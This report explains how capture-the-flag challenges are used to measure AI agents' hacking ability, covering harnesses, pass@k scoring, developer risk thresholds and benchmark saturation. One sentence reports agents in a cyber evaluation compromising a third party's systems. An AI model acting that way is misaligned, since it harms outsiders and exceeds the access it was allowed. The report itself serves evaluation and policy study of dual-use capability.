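# Capture-the-flag tests as a measure of AI hacking ability and dual-use risk

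## What capture-the-flag challenges are and how AI models take them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is an exercise in computer security. The organiser sets up a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Whoever submits the flag solves the challenge. Students learn from CTF challenges, and hackers compete in them for prizes. In recent years AI developers and government bodies have also given them to language models, because a model that can find and use weaknesses in software could help both those who repair software and those who attack it.

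A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, and much of the skill in hacking is in turning one into the other. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. The flaw in a CTF challenge is normally not a zero-day, even though the solver has to discover it, because the challenge's author put it there.

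### Where the format comes from

Capture the flag is named after the outdoor game. The hacker conference DEF CON has run a well-known contest since 1996, according to *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021). CTF Wiki, a community reference work, traces the contest to the fourth DEF CON, where it offered hackers an alternative to attacking each other for real. For about the first five years, the contest had no clear rules or purpose-built platform. Enthusiasts ran it, and teams brought their own machines to defend.

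That early contest was an attack-defence game, in which each team must keep its own set of vulnerable services patched and running while breaking into the other teams' services. Such games are hard to referee, partly because a team could make itself completely safe by switching everything off. Organisers must therefore keep checking that each service still responds, as LegitBS, the group that then ran the DEF CON contest, explained in *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016). They must also rule out defences so strong that nobody could score.

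The other kind is the "jeopardy" contest, a board of stand-alone challenges worth points, which teams can solve in more or less any order. DEF CON has traditionally used jeopardy for its qualifying round, with over a thousand teams, and attack-defence for the final. Jeopardy is now the usual format at public events.

Jeopardy is also the format that AI evaluators adopted. It suits them because a stand-alone challenge needs no opponent, stays the same for every solver, and can be marked by a computer. The drawback is that no opponent responds to what the solver does. Janse van Rensburg and Baker regard jeopardy contests as more like games than attack-defence contests, and less representative of realistic security skills, although they think a careful choice of challenges can largely make up for this.

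Machines played the harder format before anyone tried it with language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a tournament for computers only, in which seven systems competed over 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. One autonomous system, Mayhem, then entered the DEF CON final against human teams. It came last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but LegitBS (2016) noted that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Mayhem was purpose-built, while most of the models that take CTF challenges today are general-purpose.

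Most jeopardy contests draw on the same six categories:

| Category | What the solver gets | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web | A running website, sometimes with its source code | Make the site give up data that it should protect |
| Reverse engineering ("rev") | A compiled program without readable source code | Work out how the program operates and extract the flag |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn", from "own") | A running service, at easier levels with the program behind it | Find input that makes the service misbehave and release the flag |
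| Cryptography ("crypto") | An encrypted message, or a service that uses a flawed scheme | Find the mistake in the scheme and recover the secret |
| Forensics | A damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic | Identify the format and find the hidden data |
| Miscellaneous ("misc") | Anything else, including puzzles and mazes | Varies |

Harder events concentrate on web, reverse engineering and binary exploitation, which come closest to real attacks, while beginners' events have more room for puzzles. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021), an analysis of 15,963 written solutions, found that cryptography and network security dominate and that the human side of security, such as tricking people into giving access, gets little attention. A model can therefore do very well at CTF challenges without showing any skill at deceiving people.

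### One challenge from brief to flag

Suppose an organiser builds a website for an imaginary town library. In a two-sentence brief, the organiser explains that the librarians keep a private noticeboard and that the flag is on it. The organiser also supplies the address of the live site and a folder containing a copy of its code. The copy behaves like the live site, except that its noticeboard holds a dummy flag.

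The solver first looks around the site as any visitor would, then reads the code to learn how the site decides who may see what. The challenge's author has left a mistake in that process, which is the vulnerability. The solver has to find the mistake, work out how to exploit it, test the attack on the copy, correct it when it fails, and then use it on the live site. If it works, the solver can read the noticeboard, which includes a line such as library{late-fees-waived}. The solver pastes this line into a form, and the challenge ends when a program confirms that it matches the stored answer.

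A flag is a fixed label followed by text in braces. This format lets solvers recognise when they have finished, and organisers don't need a judge. Some organisers fill the braces with random characters. Others use a joke, which solvers can sometimes guess once they have recovered half of it. The scoring program checks only the string, so the intended solution, a shortcut the author overlooked and a lucky guess all earn the same points.

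Challenges in AI tests are built in much the same way. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four professional-level competitions. Each has a description, starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. In the paper's worked example, too, the local files hold a dummy flag and the server holds the real one. Because many tasks were too hard for the models of the time, *Cybench* also splits them into smaller questions so that models can earn partial credit. In a sample run on the worked example, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the final one, for the flag. It missed the question about which file contained a key flaw, though the next question included the file's name. Capturing a flag is therefore good evidence that an attack worked, but weaker evidence that the solver fully understood it.

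### How a model takes the test

A language model by itself only produces text. To take a CTF challenge, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that can run commands and use tools over many steps is called an agent.

Zhang and colleagues describe the process as a loop with three parts. At each step, the model receives its memory and writes a response that contains an action, usually a single command. The harness runs the command on the test machine, and the output goes into the model's memory for the next step. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In Cybench, the memory held only the original instructions and the last three rounds, so the model was also asked to keep a running log of what it had tried.

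The test machine usually runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for security work, with many of the usual tools already installed. The target sits on a separate machine or in a separate container (a sealed-off compartment of a computer) that the agent can reach only over a private network. DeepRed, a set of ten challenges presented in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026), uses this setup, offers optional web search and records everything each agent does. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) explains that InterCode-CTF, a simpler test with 100 challenges from a high-school-level practice site, needs only a container, a problem statement and a stored answer.

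Isolating the test environment protects outsiders as well as the test result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. In this report, "harness" means the agent harness unless the text says otherwise. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent always tests the model and the harness together. On Cybench, with the standard harness and the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solved seven of the 40 tasks. With a harness that offered a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight and GPT-4o only four. These numbers are small and chance may explain some of the difference, but they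 suggest that a more powerful harness does not necessarily help every model.

Evaluators also limit every test by steps, time, money or tokens, which are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In 2024 Cybench allowed 15 steps per task in its main runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular have since set far higher limits, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A failed challenge therefore means that the model failed within a certain budget, and readers need to know what that budget was.

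OpenAI's test of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, is a fairly typical example of how a developer puts these parts together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company selected publicly available challenges in five categories: web, reverse engineering, binary exploitation, cryptography and miscellaneous. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels by the knowledge they require, and OpenAI reported results only for the professional ones. Challenges at that level had to require a chain of at least two exploitation steps and could not be solvable just by copying a textbook example. The model worked on a Linux machine that had common security tools but no graphical display, and it operated the tools through a harness. It made 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI reported pass@12. The company has since retired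 its CTF set because newer models score too high for the set to distinguish between them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Counting repeated attempts

The same agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so evaluators run it repeatedly. One way to score these runs is pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt.

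For one task the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>.

With *p* = 20% and twelve attempts, this gives 1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 93%. With *p* = 5%, it gives about 46%. The table adds a few more values, and its last column shows the chance that every attempt succeeds, which Anthropic writes as pass^k.

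| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in twelve | Twelve successes in twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 46% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 93% | practically 0 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.02% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 28% |

An agent that fails four times out of five therefore looks almost perfect under pass@12. Unlike pass@1, pass@12 measures whether the agent has the ability at all, for someone who can keep trying. In a CTF challenge, that person loses little by failing and knows at once from the flag when an attempt has succeeded. At around $10 per attempt, AISI's average, a dozen attempts cost about $120.

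Pass@1 tells the evaluator how far anyone can rely on the agent. That matters more where failures have consequences, for example because a string of clumsy attempts alerts the defenders. For this reason OpenAI used pass@1, over three attempts, on another of its tests, CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit publicly known flaws in real web applications. (OpenAI ran it in what the benchmark calls its "zero-day" configuration. There the term means only that the model gets no description of the flaw.)

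For a whole set of challenges, pass@1 and pass@12 can't be converted into each other, because the relationship depends on how a model's successes are spread across the challenges. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 20%. If the first has a 20% chance of solving any challenge on each attempt, its pass@12 will be about 93%. If the second always solves a fifth of the challenges and never solves the rest, its pass@12 will still be 20%. A wide gap between the two measures therefore means that the model solves many challenges only occasionally, while a narrow gap means that it mostly solves a challenge either reliably or not at all.

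Why 16 attempts for a measure about twelve? Twelve attempts at a challenge would yield a plain yes or no, which depends a good deal on luck. Extra attempts allow a steadier estimate. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With *n* attempts and *c* successes, the evaluator works out how often a random choice of *k* attempts from the *n* would contain no success, and subtracts that from one:

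pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If an agent solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, a random dozen will include the lucky attempt three times out of four, so the challenge counts as 75% solved. Two successes bring it to 95%. Simply putting the observed rate of one in 16 into the earlier formula would give about 54%, and the 2021 paper shows that this shortcut comes out too low on average.

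OpenAI may have calculated its score slightly differently. It describes the score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt) but does not define "best set". If the phrase means the most successful 12 of the 16 attempts, any challenge with a single success counts as solved, and the measure is really pass@16. A 5% chance of success per attempt would then produce a score of 56% instead of 46%. The phrase could also mean something else, such as the best of several configurations.

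Other evaluators calculate success rates differently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports average success rates on the harder challenges over five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, which estimates pass@1. Percentages from AISI and OpenAI therefore don't belong in the same ranking, even where both describe "CTF performance".

### Capability, uplift and risk

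All CTF scores measure capability, meaning what a model can do with a given harness and budget. Readers often want to know the model's uplift (how much it adds to what people can do) or its risk (how much harm will follow), which these scores don't measure.

A model's capability can differ widely from the uplift it gives people. Suppose a model working alone solves five out of ten challenges. Beginners solve one without the model and six with it, since they sometimes supply a step at which the model gets stuck. Experts solve nine either way, but finish in half the time with the model. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the uplift is large for beginners and consists only of saved time for experts. The beginners' uplift could also have been smaller than the capability suggests if they had not known how to direct the model or had not trusted its correct answers. Only an experiment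 with people can measure uplift. The time saved matters too, as OpenAI writes that uplift in serious cyber operations often consists of easing limits on people, time or money.

Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, which systems they can reach, how well others defend those systems, and what safeguards the developer has put in place. It depends too on how much the model helps defenders, who can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Hacking ability is therefore dual-use, meaning that it can be used both to protect and to harm. A rise in capability could in principle lower total harm if defenders used it sooner than attackers did.

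Evaluators are careful about inferring real-world attack ability from CTF results. OpenAI says CTF tests cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills", and it prefers to assess the most serious cyber risks by looking at whole campaigns rather than single actions. Even after adding attacks on simulated networks to its CTF tests, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

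Developers' own rules distinguish less clearly between uplift and what a model can do by itself. OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. That is close to a definition of uplift, but the three tests OpenAI mainly relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex, including CTF challenges, all measured what the model could do by itself.

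## Why solving a challenge is read as a sign of dual-use ability

A model that captures a flag normally harms nobody, because the tester built the target in order to have it attacked. Developers still treat a high score as a warning. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. To solve the challenge, the model needs a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program and turning it into a working exploit.
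2. Attackers who did severe harm in the past needed that skill too.
3. A model with the skill may therefore remove an obstacle for future attackers.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the skill is scarce. Attackers also need an internet connection, but a tool that supplied one would hardly change the number of successful attacks. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises developers to break an attack into stages and look for bottlenecks, which it notes can come at any stage. If criminals already break into many companies but struggle to turn stolen data into money, a model that excels at exploits will help them less than its score would lead one to expect.

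The other steps in this inference can also fail. A model can guess the flag without having the skill the challenge is meant to test. Finding a flaw in a 200-line program may also have little in common with finding one in a bank's network.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Suppose the town library from the earlier example hires someone to test its website. The tester looks for the mistake and tries out an attack on the copy, as a thief would. The tester may also build a complete exploit, since a demonstration is a good way to convince a busy maintainer that a flaw is real. Their work differs only after that, when the tester writes to the librarians and the thief copies the noticeboard.

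A CTF challenge ends before that point. The scoring program checks whether the submitted flag matches the correct one, and the solver had permission to attack from the start. The score therefore doesn't show what users will want from the model, or how it would respond to a request to attack a stranger's system.

Harder capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges still wouldn't separate dual-use ability from harmful action. In its rules for user requests, OpenAI classes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning as "high risk dual use". A request counts as a "harmful action" once it enables unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems. The difference is largely whether the system's owner has given permission and whether the act does damage, and neither changes in a CTF challenge, however advanced the technique.

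### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns the three-step argument into a procedure. It sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity, it has two capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards. Both refer to "hardened" targets, systems whose owners have taken extra steps to secure them.

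| Level | What the model can do | When safeguards must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. This includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Before release |
| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help; or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets | During development as well |

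A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack more frequent or larger, while one at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold "pretty vague". It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model might give human attackers an enormous boost long before it could automate their work. The wording partly addresses this objection, since High "includes" the two kinds of automation and so could also cover other ways of removing bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, brings human attackers into the definition. Its equivalent of High describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", although the examples of how this happens are still the two kinds of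 automation.

### Three skills and three tests

To decide what to measure, OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm through either of the two routes in the High definition. It concluded that all of them had required the same three skills, and it assigned a test to each skill.

| Skill | Test | Main limits of the test, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations | Professional-level CTF challenges | Scripted attack paths and isolated skills |
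| Automating an attack from start to finish in pursuit of a goal | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | No hardened target whose defenders might interrupt the attack, and less clutter than in a network people have used for years |
| Working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real web applications | Web applications only, which matter less broadly than flaws in operating systems |

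OpenAI does not name the incidents alongside this list, so outsiders can't check the analysis. The analysis also covers only attacks that did severe harm, so it can show what the attackers had in common, but not how many other groups had the same skills and never did anything comparable. A model that lacks one of the skills probably can't run such an attack alone, but a model with all three might still be unable to.

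This is one reason to treat success on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's own reason is that each test is easier than the real activity it represents. A CTF challenge, for example, doesn't require the solver to invent false identities, disguise its activity or adapt to an opponent. A model could pass all three tests and still fail against a company that monitors its network.

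"Necessary" also applies only to a model that acts alone, because a human team can supply whatever skill the model lacks. A model that writes excellent exploits but can't plan a campaign would fail the Cyber Range, but it could still be very useful to a gang that plans its own campaigns.

The method also works less well for the Critical level, because past incidents can't show which skills an unprecedented threat requires. When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached Critical, it cited exploit-writing tests and expert assessments on hardened software.

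### Why such a test rules out better than it rules in

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that failing some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove it has.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 could run real attacks. All 20 pass a CTF test, and so do 30 of the 80 harmless models, because the test is easier than a real attack.

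| Invented example | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could run real attacks | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Could not | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before the test, a given model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it fails, the chance drops to 0% (0 in 50). If it passes, the chance rises to 40% (20 in 50). A pass therefore doubles the probability, but most models that pass are harmless.

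A second test can improve on this if it fails some of the harmless models that passed the first. Suppose all 20 dangerous models pass the second test, while 20 of the 30 remaining harmless ones fail. A model that passed both tests would then have a 20 in 30 chance of being dangerous. This is the argument for using three tests, although the gain is probably smaller in practice, since a model that does well on one hacking test is likely to do well on the next.

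The test becomes less informative as models improve. If 70 of the 80 harmless models in the same example pass the original test, a model that passes has a 20 in 90, or 22%, chance of being dangerous, which is hardly more than the 20% the evaluator started with. A failure would still be informative, but only ten models would fail. Once every model passes, the test no longer helps the evaluator distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

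The zero in the "fail" column is the most fragile number in the table because it depends on every dangerous model showing its full ability in the test. If two of the 20 dangerous models failed because of a poor harness or a small budget, a model that fails would have a 2 in 52 chance of being dangerous, or about 4%. That may be too high when the possible harm is thousands of deaths. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. Even so, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because other people may later find better ways to use it.

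### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI's CTF scores rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model it treated as High. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High, but it could no longer rule this out because the model, unlike earlier ones, had passed the thresholds on all three tests.

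A comparison with GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, which OpenAI had not rated High, shows where the change came from.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF challenges | Same score | Same score |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The CTF score can't have been the deciding factor, because both models had the same score and met that condition. By far the largest difference between them was on the Cyber Range.

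The CVE-Bench result is harder to interpret. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on "operational consistency", the skill it uses CVE-Bench to measure. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, or 102 attempts in all, so a gap of three percentage points is about three attempts and could easily be luck. If the model's status had depended on CVE-Bench alone, that gap would have been weak evidence for the decision.

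Results from outside testing were less dramatic. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own challenges, which also required retrieving a hidden flag. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model, reached 100%, 80% and 53%. This comparison is rough because Irregular did not use the same harness throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder set of multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints.

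OpenAI was asking whether it could still show that the model was unable to run serious attacks. On its own three tests it could not, though the results don't prove that the model could run such attacks. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership approves or rejects.

OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to the next level, Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached that level. This was a provisional position while the company gathered more evidence, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had reached Critical.

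### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Many security professionals would question the second step of the inference, because a CTF challenge differs so much from a real attack. The challenge's designer has planted a flaw and made sure it can lead to the flag, so the solver knows that a solution exists and can keep trying. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. The attacker also has to deal with defenders, separate what matters from a lot of irrelevant detail, and coordinate many actions over time.

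Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) makes a detailed version of this case. The firm carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems, and so has a commercial interest in the value of human testers. It has also seen what the models can do: one of its staff used an AI agent at a CTF event in 2026 and was astonished by the results. Even so, the firm thinks that the jump from automated CTF to automated penetration testing "remains big", and it gives five differences:

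- A CTF challenge has one goal, while a penetration tester searches a vast system for many separate weaknesses.
- The flag proves success. A tester has to work out whether an apparent flaw is a real one, for example whether the exposed data was meant to be public.
- Challenges are small and self-contained, while clients' systems can have millions of lines of code.
- A tester has to explain each finding and judge how serious it is.
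- Breaking the rules of a CTF event leads to disqualification at worst. A tester who strays outside the agreed scope can do disastrous damage.

These five differences are good reasons to doubt that a model could replace a penetration tester, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help a criminal. A criminal doesn't write a report or respect an agreed scope, needs only one way in, and can often tell from a working exploit that the flaw is real. Of the five, the size of real systems probably protects potential victims best.

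Even this protection is incomplete. Include Security observes that people who find real vulnerabilities with AI often seem to turn the problem into something like a CTF challenge by narrowing the search and telling the model what kind of flaw to look for. Someone with enough experience to do this can use a model's CTF skill against a large target. A model with a high score may therefore help skilled attackers more than beginners. Yet the Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups.

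The objection doesn't defeat a precautionary threshold, which needs only a possible link between the test and the harm. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-5.3-Codex might be able to attack real companies. The missing defenders would be a decisive problem if a developer claimed that a high CTF score proved this ability. OpenAI itself lists many of the same shortcomings.

In the invented example, a developer who takes the precaution of restricting all 50 models that pass will cover the 20 dangerous ones but also burden users of the 30 harmless ones, including defenders who want to repair their own systems. This can be worthwhile if the restrictions are light and the possible harm is enormous, but it becomes less so as the restrictions get heavier or the share of harmless models grows.

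A possible link is also a very easy standard to meet, since one can imagine some route to harm for almost any capable model. The rule therefore makes sense only while there are tests that some models fail. OpenAI's CTF set was such a test until newer models began to pass it.

### How Anthropic, Google and others set their thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' cyber thresholds are based on a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or on one that can carry out a whole attack without human help. As of February 2026, Amazon's threshold was mainly about helping a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta had a threshold for the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows good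 security practice. Nearly every developer also treated the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step. Few developers explain how much help counts as "significant", which leaves much to each company's judgement.

Anthropic, by contrast, currently has no capability threshold specifically for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks in effect since July 8, sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. The Frontier Model Forum's report attributes a "Cyber Operations" threshold to Anthropic, but the report is dated February 13, 2026, eleven days before the company published a complete rewrite of its policy.

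Anthropic addresses the risk of cyber offence in a separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with a California law on AI transparency. Anthropic describes the framework as a tiered system for judging what models can do in each area of risk. In 2026, Anthropic also released one of its models in two versions and blocked high-risk cyber abilities in the version for general use.

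The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives CTF results no defined role. Anthropic writes there that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic publishes cyber results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. When it compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with an earlier model, it named four cyber tests, none of them a conventional CTF set: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

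Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) includes a cyber threshold called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because the definition combines uplift and harm, even a perfect CTF score could not establish whether a model meets it.

Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a threshold. It sets "alert thresholds" low enough that an alert should come before the model can cross the real threshold between two assessments. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. If Google then finds that the model is still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may simply adjust the alert. OpenAI, by contrast, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached High while it was still unclear whether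 it had. Google does not mention CTF challenges when describing its early warning evaluations, but they would suit the purpose because a warning can be useful without being conclusive.

OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical don't mention CTF challenges either. The company linked the challenges to those levels in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it can choose different tests for the next model without changing the definitions.

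## Scores on fixed sets of challenges

If evaluators give the same challenges to models released years apart and keep the harness, budget and scoring rule the same, any rise in scores too large to be luck must come from the models. Few published series of scores meet these conditions for long, because evaluators drop broken challenges, raise budgets and replace whole sets. The scores still leave little doubt that models have become far better at CTF challenges since 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

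### Three public sets

InterCode-CTF comes from *InterCode* (2023), a paper about testing models that write code and see what happens when it runs. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. For *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), Shao, Jancheska and colleagues started with 568 challenges from CSAW, an annual contest at New York University. They included the 200 they had managed to check, since old challenges often depend on outdated software and stop working. Cybench followed two months later with 40 challenges.

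| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | picoCTF | CSAW qualifying rounds and finals, 2017–2023 | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert, 2022–2024 |
| Level | High school | University | Professional |
| Measure of difficulty | Points | Points, from 1 to 500 | Time until the first human team solved it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours |
| Best early result | GPT-4, 40 of 100 | GPT-4, about 10 of 200 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 of 40 |

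Zhang and colleagues, who built Cybench, consider points subjective because organisers assign them before anyone has competed. First solve time is based on what people did, but it is the fastest team's time, so most solvers would need longer. It also depends on how strong the competing teams were, which makes times from different competitions hard to compare.

The three sets nevertheless clearly differ in difficulty. InterCode-CTF's creators took 3.5 minutes on average to solve its tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared one of the hardest-rated challenges in NYU CTF Bench to a Cybench challenge that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. Several other Cybench challenges took hours.

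The early results are now mainly of historical interest. On NYU CTF Bench, each model had five tries at every challenge and needed only one success. GPT-4 still solved only about 5% of the set, and none of the 52 cryptography challenges, the largest category. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved about 4% each, while the open models Mixtral and Llama 3 solved nothing. (These totals follow from the percentages that Shao and colleagues give for each category.)

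On Cybench, with one attempt per challenge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges, GPT-4o solved 12.5%, and Llama 3 70B, the weakest of the eight models, solved 5%. First solve time, the time the fastest human team took on a challenge, predicted these results well. Together, the models solved 73% of the challenges that a human team had solved within 11 minutes, and none of the others.

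Claude 3's early results on NYU CTF Bench would have earned it 1,500 points in the 2022 CSAW final but none in the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, so contamination (exposure in training to test tasks or their solutions) may have helped with the older challenges. Researchers were still using the set in 2026. *CTFusion* (2026) breaks down its results by year and round, which makes it easier to spot models that do better on old challenges than on new ones.

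### InterCode-CTF reaches its ceiling

InterCode-CTF remained a useful test for 16 months. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported a score of 95% and declared the set saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for it to measure differences between them. Earlier tests had produced scores of 40% with GPT-4, 29% with Google's Gemini 1.0, and 72% with EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools.

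These four percentages are not all based on the same number of tasks. The 95% is 81 of 85 tasks and Google's 29% is 24 of 81, while the other two results cover all 100. The 95% result excludes 15 tasks for good reasons: twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the model to look at images, and one no longer matched its stored flag. Counting all 15 as failures would lower the score to 81%, still about twice GPT-4's original result.

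A bigger problem is that the set contains few binary and web exploitation tasks, which are among the closest to real attacks. Only one binary exploitation task remained, which the agent solved, and only two web exploitation tasks. Even the full set of 100 has only six tasks in these two categories, while a third of it consists of "general skills". The 95% score therefore shows that models had mastered high-school exercises, mostly in general skills, reverse engineering and cryptography, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could break into a running service.

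Some of the improvement came from better testing methods, which drew out ability that the models already had and earlier tests had missed. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks on a single attempt with a harness close to the original one. It solved 81 with a better harness, five attempts per task and another model, o1-preview, to help with planning.

### Cybench under different rules

Cybench has also become too easy for the best models, at least when they get a generous budget. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small security model, reports that the top score rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 challenges and a model called alias3 solved 28, a difference too small to show which model is better.

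Other evaluators have used Cybench with different rules, and their scores look as if they came from different tests:

| Source | What the models faced | What counted as success | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | 40 challenges | A flag on the only attempt, within 15 steps | 17.5% |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) | 40 challenges | A flag on at least one of ten attempts | 27% |
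| *CT0*, earlier runs | 33 challenges | A flag on at least one of three attempts, each with up to 300 interactions and $40 | 85% |
| *CT0*, main runs | 171 smaller questions from the 40 challenges | The right answer on the only attempt, with a small budget | 56.1% |

The jump from 17.5% to 85% therefore reflects better models, but also more attempts, far more steps and fewer challenges. GPT-5.5 would have scored 68% on the full set if it had failed all seven missing challenges, and 85% if it had solved them all. Both figures are several times the 2024 record, so the improvement is real, but its exact size is unknown.

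*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses yet another version, with 39 challenges. An agent may submit up to three flags per run, and its score is the average over three runs. This is close to pass@1, whereas the 85% in *CT0* is a pass@3. Readers who compare the two scores directly would underestimate the model scored by the stricter method.

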